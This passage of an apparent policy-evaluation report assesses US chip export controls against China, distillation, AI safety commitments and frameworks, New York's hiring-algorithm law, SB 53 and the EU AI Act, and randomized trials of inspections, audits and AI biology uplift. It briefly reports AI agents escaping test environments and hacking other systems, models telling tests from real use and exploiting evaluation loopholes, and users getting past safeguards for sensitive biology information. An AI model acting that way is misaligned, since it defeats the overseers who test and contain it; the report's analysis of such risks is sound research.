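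A rough calculation suggests that computing power isn't the only factor. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A developer with a third of the leader's computing power would then be a year behind, other things being equal. The American share of computing power (72%) is 7.2 times the Chinese share (10%), which would imply a lag of about 22 months. The measured average lag was seven months. National shares are a crude guide to what one developer can use for one model, and many chips run finished models rather than train new ones. Still, the difference is large enough that something else has probably helped Chinese developers keep up.

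### Explanations for the narrowing

The gap has narrowed recently, which could be due to domestic chips, more efficient methods, or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

Domestic chips are the weakest of the three explanations. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek still generated most of its models' output on Western hardware. If domestic chips had closed the gap, leading Chinese developers should have moved much of their work onto them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei nearly doubled its chip output between 2025 and 2026, so domestic chips may explain more in future.

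Chinese companies have become more efficient. SemiAnalysis mentions two techniques that make models cheaper to run: processing many users' requests in large batches, and running the two stages of answering a request on separate groups of chips. But American companies can use the same techniques once they know about them. Efficiency therefore helps explain how Chinese developers cope with scarce chips, but it is a weaker explanation for why they gained on their rivals, unless scarcity led them to find improvements that American companies were slow to adopt.

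Distillation would help followers more than leaders, because only a follower has a stronger model to copy. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials, in talks in July, had defended it as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

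Even if the companies did distill American models, as the agencies allege, that doesn't show how good their models would have been without distillation, which is the counterfactual that matters. Everyone quoted also has an interest in the answer. For American officials, distillation is a more comfortable explanation than a failure of the chip controls, and people close to Chinese developers would prefer to credit their engineers.

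Several kinds of evidence could help show whether Chinese progress came mainly from distillation or from efficiency. If it came mainly from distillation, it should slow when American companies block suspicious accounts. Chinese models should also be strongest on the kinds of task that the copied answers covered, and they should rarely overtake the models they learned from. If it came mainly from efficiency, Chinese developers should make similar progress on new tasks and after losing access. The companies' account records and training data would be the best evidence, but they are private. A persistent lag is consistent with distillation, but also with a shortage of chips.

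The explanations are also partly linked. Distillation, or learning from another model's answers, takes less computing power than developing the same abilities independently, so scarce chips make it more attractive. Suppose the controls would have added six months to the lag if Chinese developers had not adapted, but the shortage pushed them into distillation, which recovered four of those months. The net effect of the controls would then be two months, but an evaluator who treated distillation as unrelated would credit the controls with six.

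The controls have probably lengthened the lag, but nobody has measured by how much. Distillation and efficiency are more plausible reasons for the narrowing than domestic chips, but there isn't enough public evidence to determine how much each of the two contributed.

### A score for each aim

The aims need separate scores because some of them conflict. Denying chips to China serves the military aim, but the government has to relax the controls to use them for revenue or concessions. The scores below use the four-point scales for outcome and contribution introduced with the sanctions cases.

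| Aim | Outcome | Contribution of the controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow China's military uses of AI | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Keep a lead in computing power | 4 | 3 |
| Keep a lead in AI models | 3 | Indeterminate, probably 2 or 3 |
| Win concessions from China | 3 | 2 |
| Raise revenue | 2 | Indeterminate |

There is no good public measure of whether the controls have achieved their military aim. Blanchard (2024), in *A sanctions guidebook for policymakers*, would judge controls on chips sold to Russia by the cost and quality of Russian weapons. The equivalent for China would be the speed and cost of its weapons programmes, but these are secret. Even the low estimate of smuggling is 290,000 H100-equivalents, so a military laboratory that needed a few thousand could probably have obtained them. The controls could still have slowed such a laboratory by making chips more expensive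 and deliveries less certain.

The evidence is strongest for the lead in computing power. The measured gap is very large, and it is easy to trace how the rules led to Huawei's difficulties. Huawei's manufacturer can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer can. Blanchard believes the 2022 controls would not have restricted China for long unless Japan and the Netherlands had also limited exports of chipmaking equipment. The controls' contribution scores 3 rather than 4 because American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese companies even without the controls.

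In bargaining, the government did get something in return for the H20. But China had cut off rare earths during a dispute over American tariffs and export restrictions, so the exchange mostly restored a supply the United States had recently had. The November 2026 rule has not ended the truce so far. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing extended its pause on restricting exports of three critical minerals while it waited to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

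Revenue scores 2, "unclear but possibly positive", because permission to sell doesn't guarantee sales. China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the American ban, then refused them after the United States lifted it. The latest rule also has a cost. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the firm counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. This is early evidence that the rule has changed behaviour, but some of the business may resume once companies get licences.

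Supporters of the controls have a strong case on hardware. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. Critics answer that the controls gave Huawei a protected market, and that selling American chips to China would keep it dependent on them. Huawei's AI chip revenue did grow almost fourteenfold in the nine quarters to the end of 2025, according to Futurum.

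The critics' remedy looks unlikely to work in the short run. If memory limits Huawei's production, and Chinese customers buy whatever it makes, sales by Nvidia would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales much. China's refusal of the H20 also suggests that its government will favour domestic chips whatever the United States allows. Over a decade the critics may be right, because a guaranteed market gives Chinese companies a reason to invest in factories that would otherwise lose money. The controls on equipment and memory are easier to defend than the ban on selling finished chips, since they limit what Huawei can make and don't directly reduce Nvidia's sales.

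Harrell (2024), in *Has the US reached "peak sanctions"?*, blames recent failures of sanctions less on poor targeting than on policymakers who expect too much of economic tools. His point also applies to chip export controls. They have done well at limiting hardware, but the less directly an aim concerns hardware, the weaker the evidence that the controls achieve it.

### Whether a longer lead makes a catastrophe less likely

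A control that only moves danger from one country to another doesn't reduce risk, because harm counts equally wherever it falls. A military lead gained through chip controls could make Americans and their allies safer while putting people in China in greater danger. Total risk would fall only if the lead made war less likely or less destructive. The lead might deter an attack, but it might also tempt either side to strike before the balance shifts further.

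The case for export controls is stronger when the risk is misuse by terrorists. Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and users can strip out the safeguards. Suppose the release of such a model creates the risk in the earlier invented example, a 2% yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the controls delay the model by three months, they avoid 500 expected deaths (2% × 0.25 × 100,000), and more if governments use the time to build defences. The benefit disappears if someone else publishes an equally dangerous model first.

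A longer lead could also let American developers slow down and test their models more carefully without China overtaking them. But each of them competes most closely with other American companies. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, it argued that less responsible developers could take the lead, and a lead over China doesn't remove that worry while American rivals are close behind. Supporters of the controls can reply that the US government would never agree to a joint slowdown if China were level with the US, so a lead seems necessary for one, even if it isn't sufficient.

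A full evaluation would also count the ways the American lead can increase risk. A developer trying to catch up may cut its own testing, and a government that feels threatened may be less willing to negotiate limits on dangerous AI. These harms would be hard to justify if the lead didn't make American developers more cautious. An evaluator could check whether those developers delayed releases or spent more on safety when their lead grew. Export controls don't require them to do either, and a company can just as easily use the lead to develop AI faster.

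## Checking commitments and compliance

American AI developers have made public promises about safety, and some laws, unlike chip export controls, now impose safety duties on them. Outsiders can compare these promises and laws with what the companies visibly do. This comparison covers the first links of the causal chain, from a rule to compliance with it. It seldom shows whether a company acted differently because of the rule, and it can't show whether anyone is safer.

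### The White House commitments

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed on in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team then settled disagreements. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

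| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

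The paper gives the average score for the security of model weights as both 23% and 17%, because its detailed scores give Palantir full marks and its opening summary gives Palantir zero. The top figure of 92% is also misleading, because companies that make no audio or images got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to describe how they protect their model weights. The security scores are therefore a poor guide to actual security. Still, as Wang and colleagues point out, for each security indicator at least one company published enough evidence to meet it, so the others could probably disclose more without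 helping thieves.

A point can also mean little. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Meta got one for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scoring was only moderately reliable. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If each scorer awarded points at about the rate in the final scores, the two would have agreed on about half by chance, which puts Cohen's kappa at roughly 0.5. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mostly to the vague wording of the commitments.

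The larger problem is that the study has no counterfactual. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early. Every company reported what its models can do, but companies have commercial reasons to do that even without a commitment. To estimate the commitments' effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

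### What safety frameworks promise

Frontier safety frameworks are more detailed than the White House commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, whose framework has since changed, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the 12 frameworks' provisions on each criterion would score 54%.

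Nearly all the frameworks shared some gaps. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet listed. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

These scores are low partly because the companies were judged against practices that other industries took decades to develop. The ranking also depends on what the scorers count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta commits more firmly to some practices in its framework. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counts what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, disclosed that it had helped G42 write the framework that came third, but a scorer with no part in any of the frameworks would be more convincing.

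Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, and acknowledge that the process may be badly designed. For example, a company that sets a danger threshold gets credit even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Companies may also break their promises. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its tests. Stelling and colleagues suggest that raising the median score to 54% could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk, which is plausible but can't be tested with the scores.

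What OpenAI's framework commits the company to can depend on a single word. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) sorts the framework's provisions by how strongly they push someone to act. An action that a provision "demands" must be taken, one that it "requests" can be ignored, and one that it "allows" is optional.

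| Action | How strongly the framework pushes for it |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluate models for biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement risks | Requests |
| Evaluate most other risks, such as fraud or discrimination | Allows |
| Have an internal safety group recommend safeguards for the most dangerous abilities | Requests |
| Let the chief executive reject those recommendations, or decide without the group | Allows |
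| Have the board reverse the chief executive's decision where necessary | Requests |

Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI may even lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system, provided that it judges the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, says publicly what it is doing and stays more protective than the competitor.

Coggins and colleagues argue that OpenAI's framework can't demand anything because it is only a PDF file, but the same is true of every voluntary policy, so readers learn little from this about OpenAI in particular. They also conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" dangerous capabilities, though "allows" would be more accurate. Their main reason is that OpenAI removed that level from the document after finding that it played no part in the company's decisions.

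The more useful finding is that the chief executive can overrule the safety group, so nobody can predict from the framework's text whether OpenAI would hold back a dangerous model. OpenAI still tested its o3 and o4-mini models for several risks that the framework leaves optional, including deception.

### Scoring laws by their text

Researchers have started to score laws in a similar way. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses the official AI policies of seven countries and the European Union. Its criteria include whether a policy covers serious risks and whether the responsible institutions are equipped to carry it out, and it ties each score to a particular provision. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) combines expert judgement with computer analysis of the text to show how strongly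 a bill emphasises each of five aims, such as safety or competition.

Both methods are better than counting bills because they can distinguish a law that imposes safety duties from one that funds research. But both papers state that their methods don't measure whether a policy works. A law that mentions safety throughout may still have no effect if nobody enforces it.

The text being scored may not be in force. Prabhakar and colleagues note that in 2026 the EU changed the timetable for several of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. A score based on the original Act would have credited those duties on dates that no longer applied.

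### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test those tools every year for bias by sex and race. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, and the city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day. But the law doesn't limit how biased a tool may be. It relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to make employers choose fairer tools.

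The law took effect in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers that autumn as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

The counts don't show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same tool and only one be covered, and each employer judges for itself whether it is covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or evading the law, a situation that *Null Compliance* calls "null compliance."

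The compliance rate could therefore be almost anything:

| Employers covered by the law, out of 267 | Compliance rate if 14 published audits |
| --- | --- |
| 14 | 100% |
| 27 | 52% |
| 67 | 21% |
| 134 | 10% |

Even these rates assume that the law covered all 14 employers with audits, and cautious employers sometimes publish when they don't have to.

The paper lists seven possible reasons why the students found no disclosure from an employer. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. Or it may have complied in a way the students couldn't see, by notifying candidates by email or posting the documents somewhere obscure. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them.

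One employer replied that it used such tools elsewhere but, to comply with the law, not for New York jobs. The law had changed the employer's conduct, but a search for its audits would find none. Whether the change reduced discrimination depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Their main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. In American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, and perhaps most, fall below it. Some of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer took down a report with two ratios below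 0.8, though nobody outside the company knows why. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer, so employers are probably much less likely to publish bad results than good ones.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

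Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published audits. The 17 potential problems, which included doubts about auditors' independence and methods, were therefore among employers that had at least tried to comply, and they are not evidence about employers that published no audit. They also show that two sets of officials can review the same companies and reach very different conclusions about their compliance.

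The department answered that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain if they don't know that a tool rejected them, so an employer that fails to notify them as required hides its own violation. Complaints would probably be rare whether employers obeyed the law or ignored it, so a lack of them is very weak evidence of compliance.

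The comptroller found that the department could look for violations without waiting for complaints but rarely did. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer checks of published audits. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts that the department will enforce the laws it administers more aggressively under its current commissioner, with more money and staff. Recorded violations could then rise simply because officials are looking harder.

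A coder could reasonably credit the law with most of the published audits, since employers had little reason to publish them otherwise. The coder would have to record the law's effect on discrimination as "indeterminate". Although the law was binding, it had the same problem as the White House commitments, because employers could decide whether it applied to them and the city seldom checked.

### Duties for frontier developers

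California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both make frontier developers disclose how they manage serious risks, but they use different standards.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties if a model poses systemic risk |
| What they must disclose | A public safety framework, which also covers models used only inside the company | Documentation of the model and information for companies that build on it; for systemic-risk models, those that sign the Code of Practice also give the EU's AI Office a safety framework |
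| Standard for the framework | What the company itself promised | Criteria in the Code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation of the framework | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

SB 53 gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as it did when it was still a bill. The European approach is less prone to this problem because the Code sets criteria that a framework has to meet.

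Enforcement in Europe had only just begun by late 2026. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not evaluate models, restrict their sale or fine their providers until August 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). In autumn 2026 the Commission reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

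This shows that disclosure can lead a regulator to ask questions, which rarely happened in New York. It doesn't yet show that the Act has changed how either company works. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, so the dispute over scope could resemble the one over hiring tools. Other companies may also conclude that disclosing less is safer. But an investigator who can compare internal test records with a company's promises would learn far more than anyone scoring public documents.

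### When compliance is good evidence

A company can raise its compliance score without reducing risk, most simply by publishing evidence of what it already does. For example, a company that meets 15 of the 30 White House indicators could raise its score from 50% to 70% by documenting six more existing practices. Weakening a promise can also raise the score, because a weaker promise is easier to keep.

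The compliance rate can also rise because fewer employers count as covered. Suppose a law covers 20 employers that use hiring tools, and ten of them publish audits. If eight of the other ten decide that the law doesn't apply because their managers don't rely on the tools enough, the compliance rate rises from 50% to 83% (10 of 12), even though all 20 employers still use the same tools.

Required tests can also become less informative while companies continue to pass them. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could then run every required test honestly and still miss a dangerous ability.

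Compliance is good evidence that a rule reduces risk when the required action blocks a known route to harm and someone independent can check that it happened. For example, a law might require developers to store their model weights so that no single employee can copy them. Government testers could try to copy the weights at every covered company. If they failed everywhere, theft by a lone insider would very probably be harder than if they had succeeded. The evidence would be much weaker if each company instead submitted a report from an auditor it chose and paid, a problem that researchers have studied in randomised trials.

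The evaluator would still need to know whether the companies had stored their weights this way before the law, and whether thieves could get equally dangerous weights elsewhere. Records of decisions can help answer the first question. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards changed what the companies released, which is a step further along the causal chain than completing a test. Internal records could show whether the companies' frameworks had required the safeguards or the companies would have added them anyway.

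## Experiments on inspections, audits and AI misuse

Experiments can sometimes show what companies would have done without a rule, which compliance records can't. Suppose a regulator can afford to inspect 200 of 400 companies and picks them by lottery. The two groups will have roughly the same share of careless managers and old machines, and they will tend to be similar even in ways nobody thought to measure. The 200 uninspected companies therefore show roughly what would have happened to the others without inspections. If the inspected companies later have fewer accidents, either the inspections caused the difference or it arose by chance, and statisticians can calculate how often chance would produce a difference that large.

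Experimenters cannot assign stronger and weaker rules to different groups and compare how many catastrophes follow. Apart from the ethical problems, an epidemic would spread beyond the group assigned the weaker rule, leaving no comparison group. Catastrophes are also too rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in yearly risk from 2% to 1%, an experimenter would need to observe about 2,300 separate worlds in each group for a year. Experiments therefore test single links in the causal chain, such as whether auditors report honestly or whether an AI model helps a beginner complete a laboratory task.

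### Random safety inspections in California

Most workplace inspections go to companies with past violations or complaints, as Scientific American's *Job Killer?* explains, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading. But in the 1990s, California's workplace safety agency began choosing some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

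Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. Costs fell by more than injuries did, which suggests that the inspections were especially good at preventing serious injuries. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages or sales.

This evidence is unusually complete because it connects an inspection directly to the final harm. But it measures the effect of an extra inspection in a state that already had safety laws and fines, so it doesn't show how much the laws achieve. The estimate is also an average over randomly chosen workplaces, while regulators usually inspect workplaces where they expect problems. The same researchers later ran a randomised trial of a federal programme that, according to Arnold Ventures, targets workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate.

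The California result makes it more plausible that inspecting AI developers would change what they do. It is less certain that the changes would make anyone safer, because workplace inspectors know that unguarded blades cause injuries, whereas experts disagree about which practices at an AI company prevent disasters.

There are also too few frontier developers for a good experiment. Suppose a regulator inspects five of ten developers, chosen by lottery. Five developers later tighten their security, and four of those had been inspected. If inspection had no effect, a split at least this favourable to it would still occur about 10% of the time. Uninspected developers might also tighten their security because they expect to be next, which would hide part of the effect.

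Trials are more practical for rules that cover many companies. New York City could choose 200 employers by lottery, check whether its law on hiring algorithms applies to them, and survey them a year later along with a similar group it had not checked. The checks would allow the city to estimate the compliance rate, which searches for published audits could not. The survey could show whether inspection leads employers to audit their tools or select candidates more evenly.

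### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting industrial plants have to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants choose and pay the auditors, as employers do under New York's hiring law. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator. They studied all 473 plants required to use private auditors in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned half to a scheme that changed four things at once.

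| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI | What makes it harder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random | A regulator assigns auditors to developers | Few auditors can test frontier models |
| A central pool paid auditors a flat fee | Developers pay into a common fund | The fee has to cover expensive tests and expert staff |
| An independent team repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced | Government testers repeat some of the auditor's tests | Results can depend on how testers prompt the model |
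| In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy | The same | There may be no agreed correct result to compare with |

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look less suspicious than very low ones. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

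Under the new arrangement, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, or 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants under the new arrangement. Incentives therefore explain the change better than differences in the auditors' character or skill.

The plants in the new scheme also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut the most. They also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include closing a plant, for readings far above the limit.

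Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. But Gujarat already had some of the safeguards that people propose for AI audits. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, firms could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who cheated could lose their licence. Even so, nearly three in ten audits were false. This is some reason to doubt an AI law that relies on certification and rotation alone.

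The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Anthropic now lets its oversight trust approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, which resembles part of the first change. The Gujarat results don't show that this would work without the other three.

Honest auditors may also be less useful for AI than they were in Gujarat. There they measured known pollutants against a legal limit, whereas AI auditors' tests may not cover every dangerous ability. An accurate report changes little if nobody can penalise the company for bad results, as under some voluntary commitments.

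### AI help for novices in biology

Other experiments test the danger itself, for example whether AI models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work that a biological weapon would require. If the models don't help, restricting access to them can't reduce that risk much. Researchers often call these experiments uplift studies, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the label because it doesn't specify the study design, the quantity estimated or the direction of the effect.

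By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such knowledge helps people in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Between June and August 2025, they worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group anyone was in.

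Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the trial's five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing how few people had completed the core tasks, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

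The benefit of AI was much clearer for tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who worked without AI on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

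| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Assignment | Random | Random for 47 people; the other ten alternated between conditions |
| Main outcome | Completing three core laboratory tasks | Accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Result with AI, relative to without | 0.79 times | 4.16 times |
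| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The two ratios measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This reading is reasonable, but the computer-based study has weaknesses of its own. Participants knew which condition they were in, and the researchers can't rule out that some people in the comparison group secretly used AI.

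Neither study measured the effect of a safeguard. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, but the study had no group with unprotected models for comparison. A trial of safeguards would need one group with unprotected models, one with protected models and one with no AI. The difference in success rates between the unprotected group and the group with no AI is the most a safeguard could reduce success by withholding help. If 10% of people succeed with unprotected AI and 5% succeed without AI, even a perfect safeguard can prevent only half of the successes.

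### What a null result implies for later models

The laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, but this does not show that AI had no effect. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, and the top of the interval would put the rate with AI at about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, than against a moderate one.

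How far the result applies to later models depends on why the AI group didn't do better. The participants may have lacked hands-on skills that text can't easily teach, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. In that case, better models would help only slowly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Or the models may have given bad advice, a problem that could disappear with the next generation.

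*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models' advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. At least part of the null result therefore probably no longer holds, and it would be unwise to cite the trial as evidence that the models of late 2026 are safe.

The new analysis doesn't show that novices would now succeed, since they would still have to ask the right questions, understand the answers and carry out the work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI models working alone often outscored novices using AI, so people don't automatically get the full benefit of a model's capabilities. Only a new trial can measure how much the improved advice helps in the laboratory.

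A large positive result would probably stay valid longer than a null one, because later models are seldom less capable than earlier ones, although developers can add safeguards. Researchers could keep the evidence current by repeating the same tasks with each major generation of models. They would need a new internet-only group each time, because people's skills and the information available online also change.

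### From a test result to a change in risk

Suppose a trial finds that a safeguard cuts the success rate of people attempting something dangerous from 10% to 5%. The safeguard halves the overall risk only if everyone who makes an attempt uses a model that has it. Some people use other models, and others will switch to them once the safeguard gets in their way. This switching is an example of substitution, in which the restricted party moves to another supplier, model or method that the intervention doesn't reach.

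Of 100 attempts, suppose that 40 would use models covered by the safeguard, and that half of those switch to uncovered models. Without the safeguard, 10 of the 100 attempts would succeed. With it, nine do:

| Group | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never used a covered model | 60 | 10% | 6 |
| Switched to an uncovered model | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Stayed with a covered model | 20 | 5% | 1 |
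| All | 100 | 9% | 9 |

The safeguard prevents one success in ten, a cut of 10% and not 50%. When every attempt starts with the same chance of success, the proportional cut is

share of attempts using covered models × share of those that don't switch × cut measured in the trial

which here is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. The trial supplies only the last of the three numbers. The other two depend on which models people would choose and how they would react to the safeguard, so a more precise trial wouldn't make them any better known.

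The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Successes with the safeguard | Cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every attempt uses a covered model and nobody switches | 5 | 50% |
| 40 attempts use covered models and nobody switches | 8 | 20% |
| 40 use them and half switch | 9 | 10% |
| The same, but ten of the 20 who would have stayed give up | 8.5 | 15% |
| Half switch, and those who switch are the most skilled | 9.8 | 2% |

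In the last row, people who switch have an 18% chance of success, and those who stay would have had a 2% chance without the safeguard. The average for the 40 is still 10%, but the safeguard now mostly stops people who would have failed anyway. This seems realistic, since finding and running an uncovered model takes some skill. The row in which ten people give up shows the opposite error, because a trial that pays volunteers to keep trying can't measure how many real attackers a safeguard would discourage.

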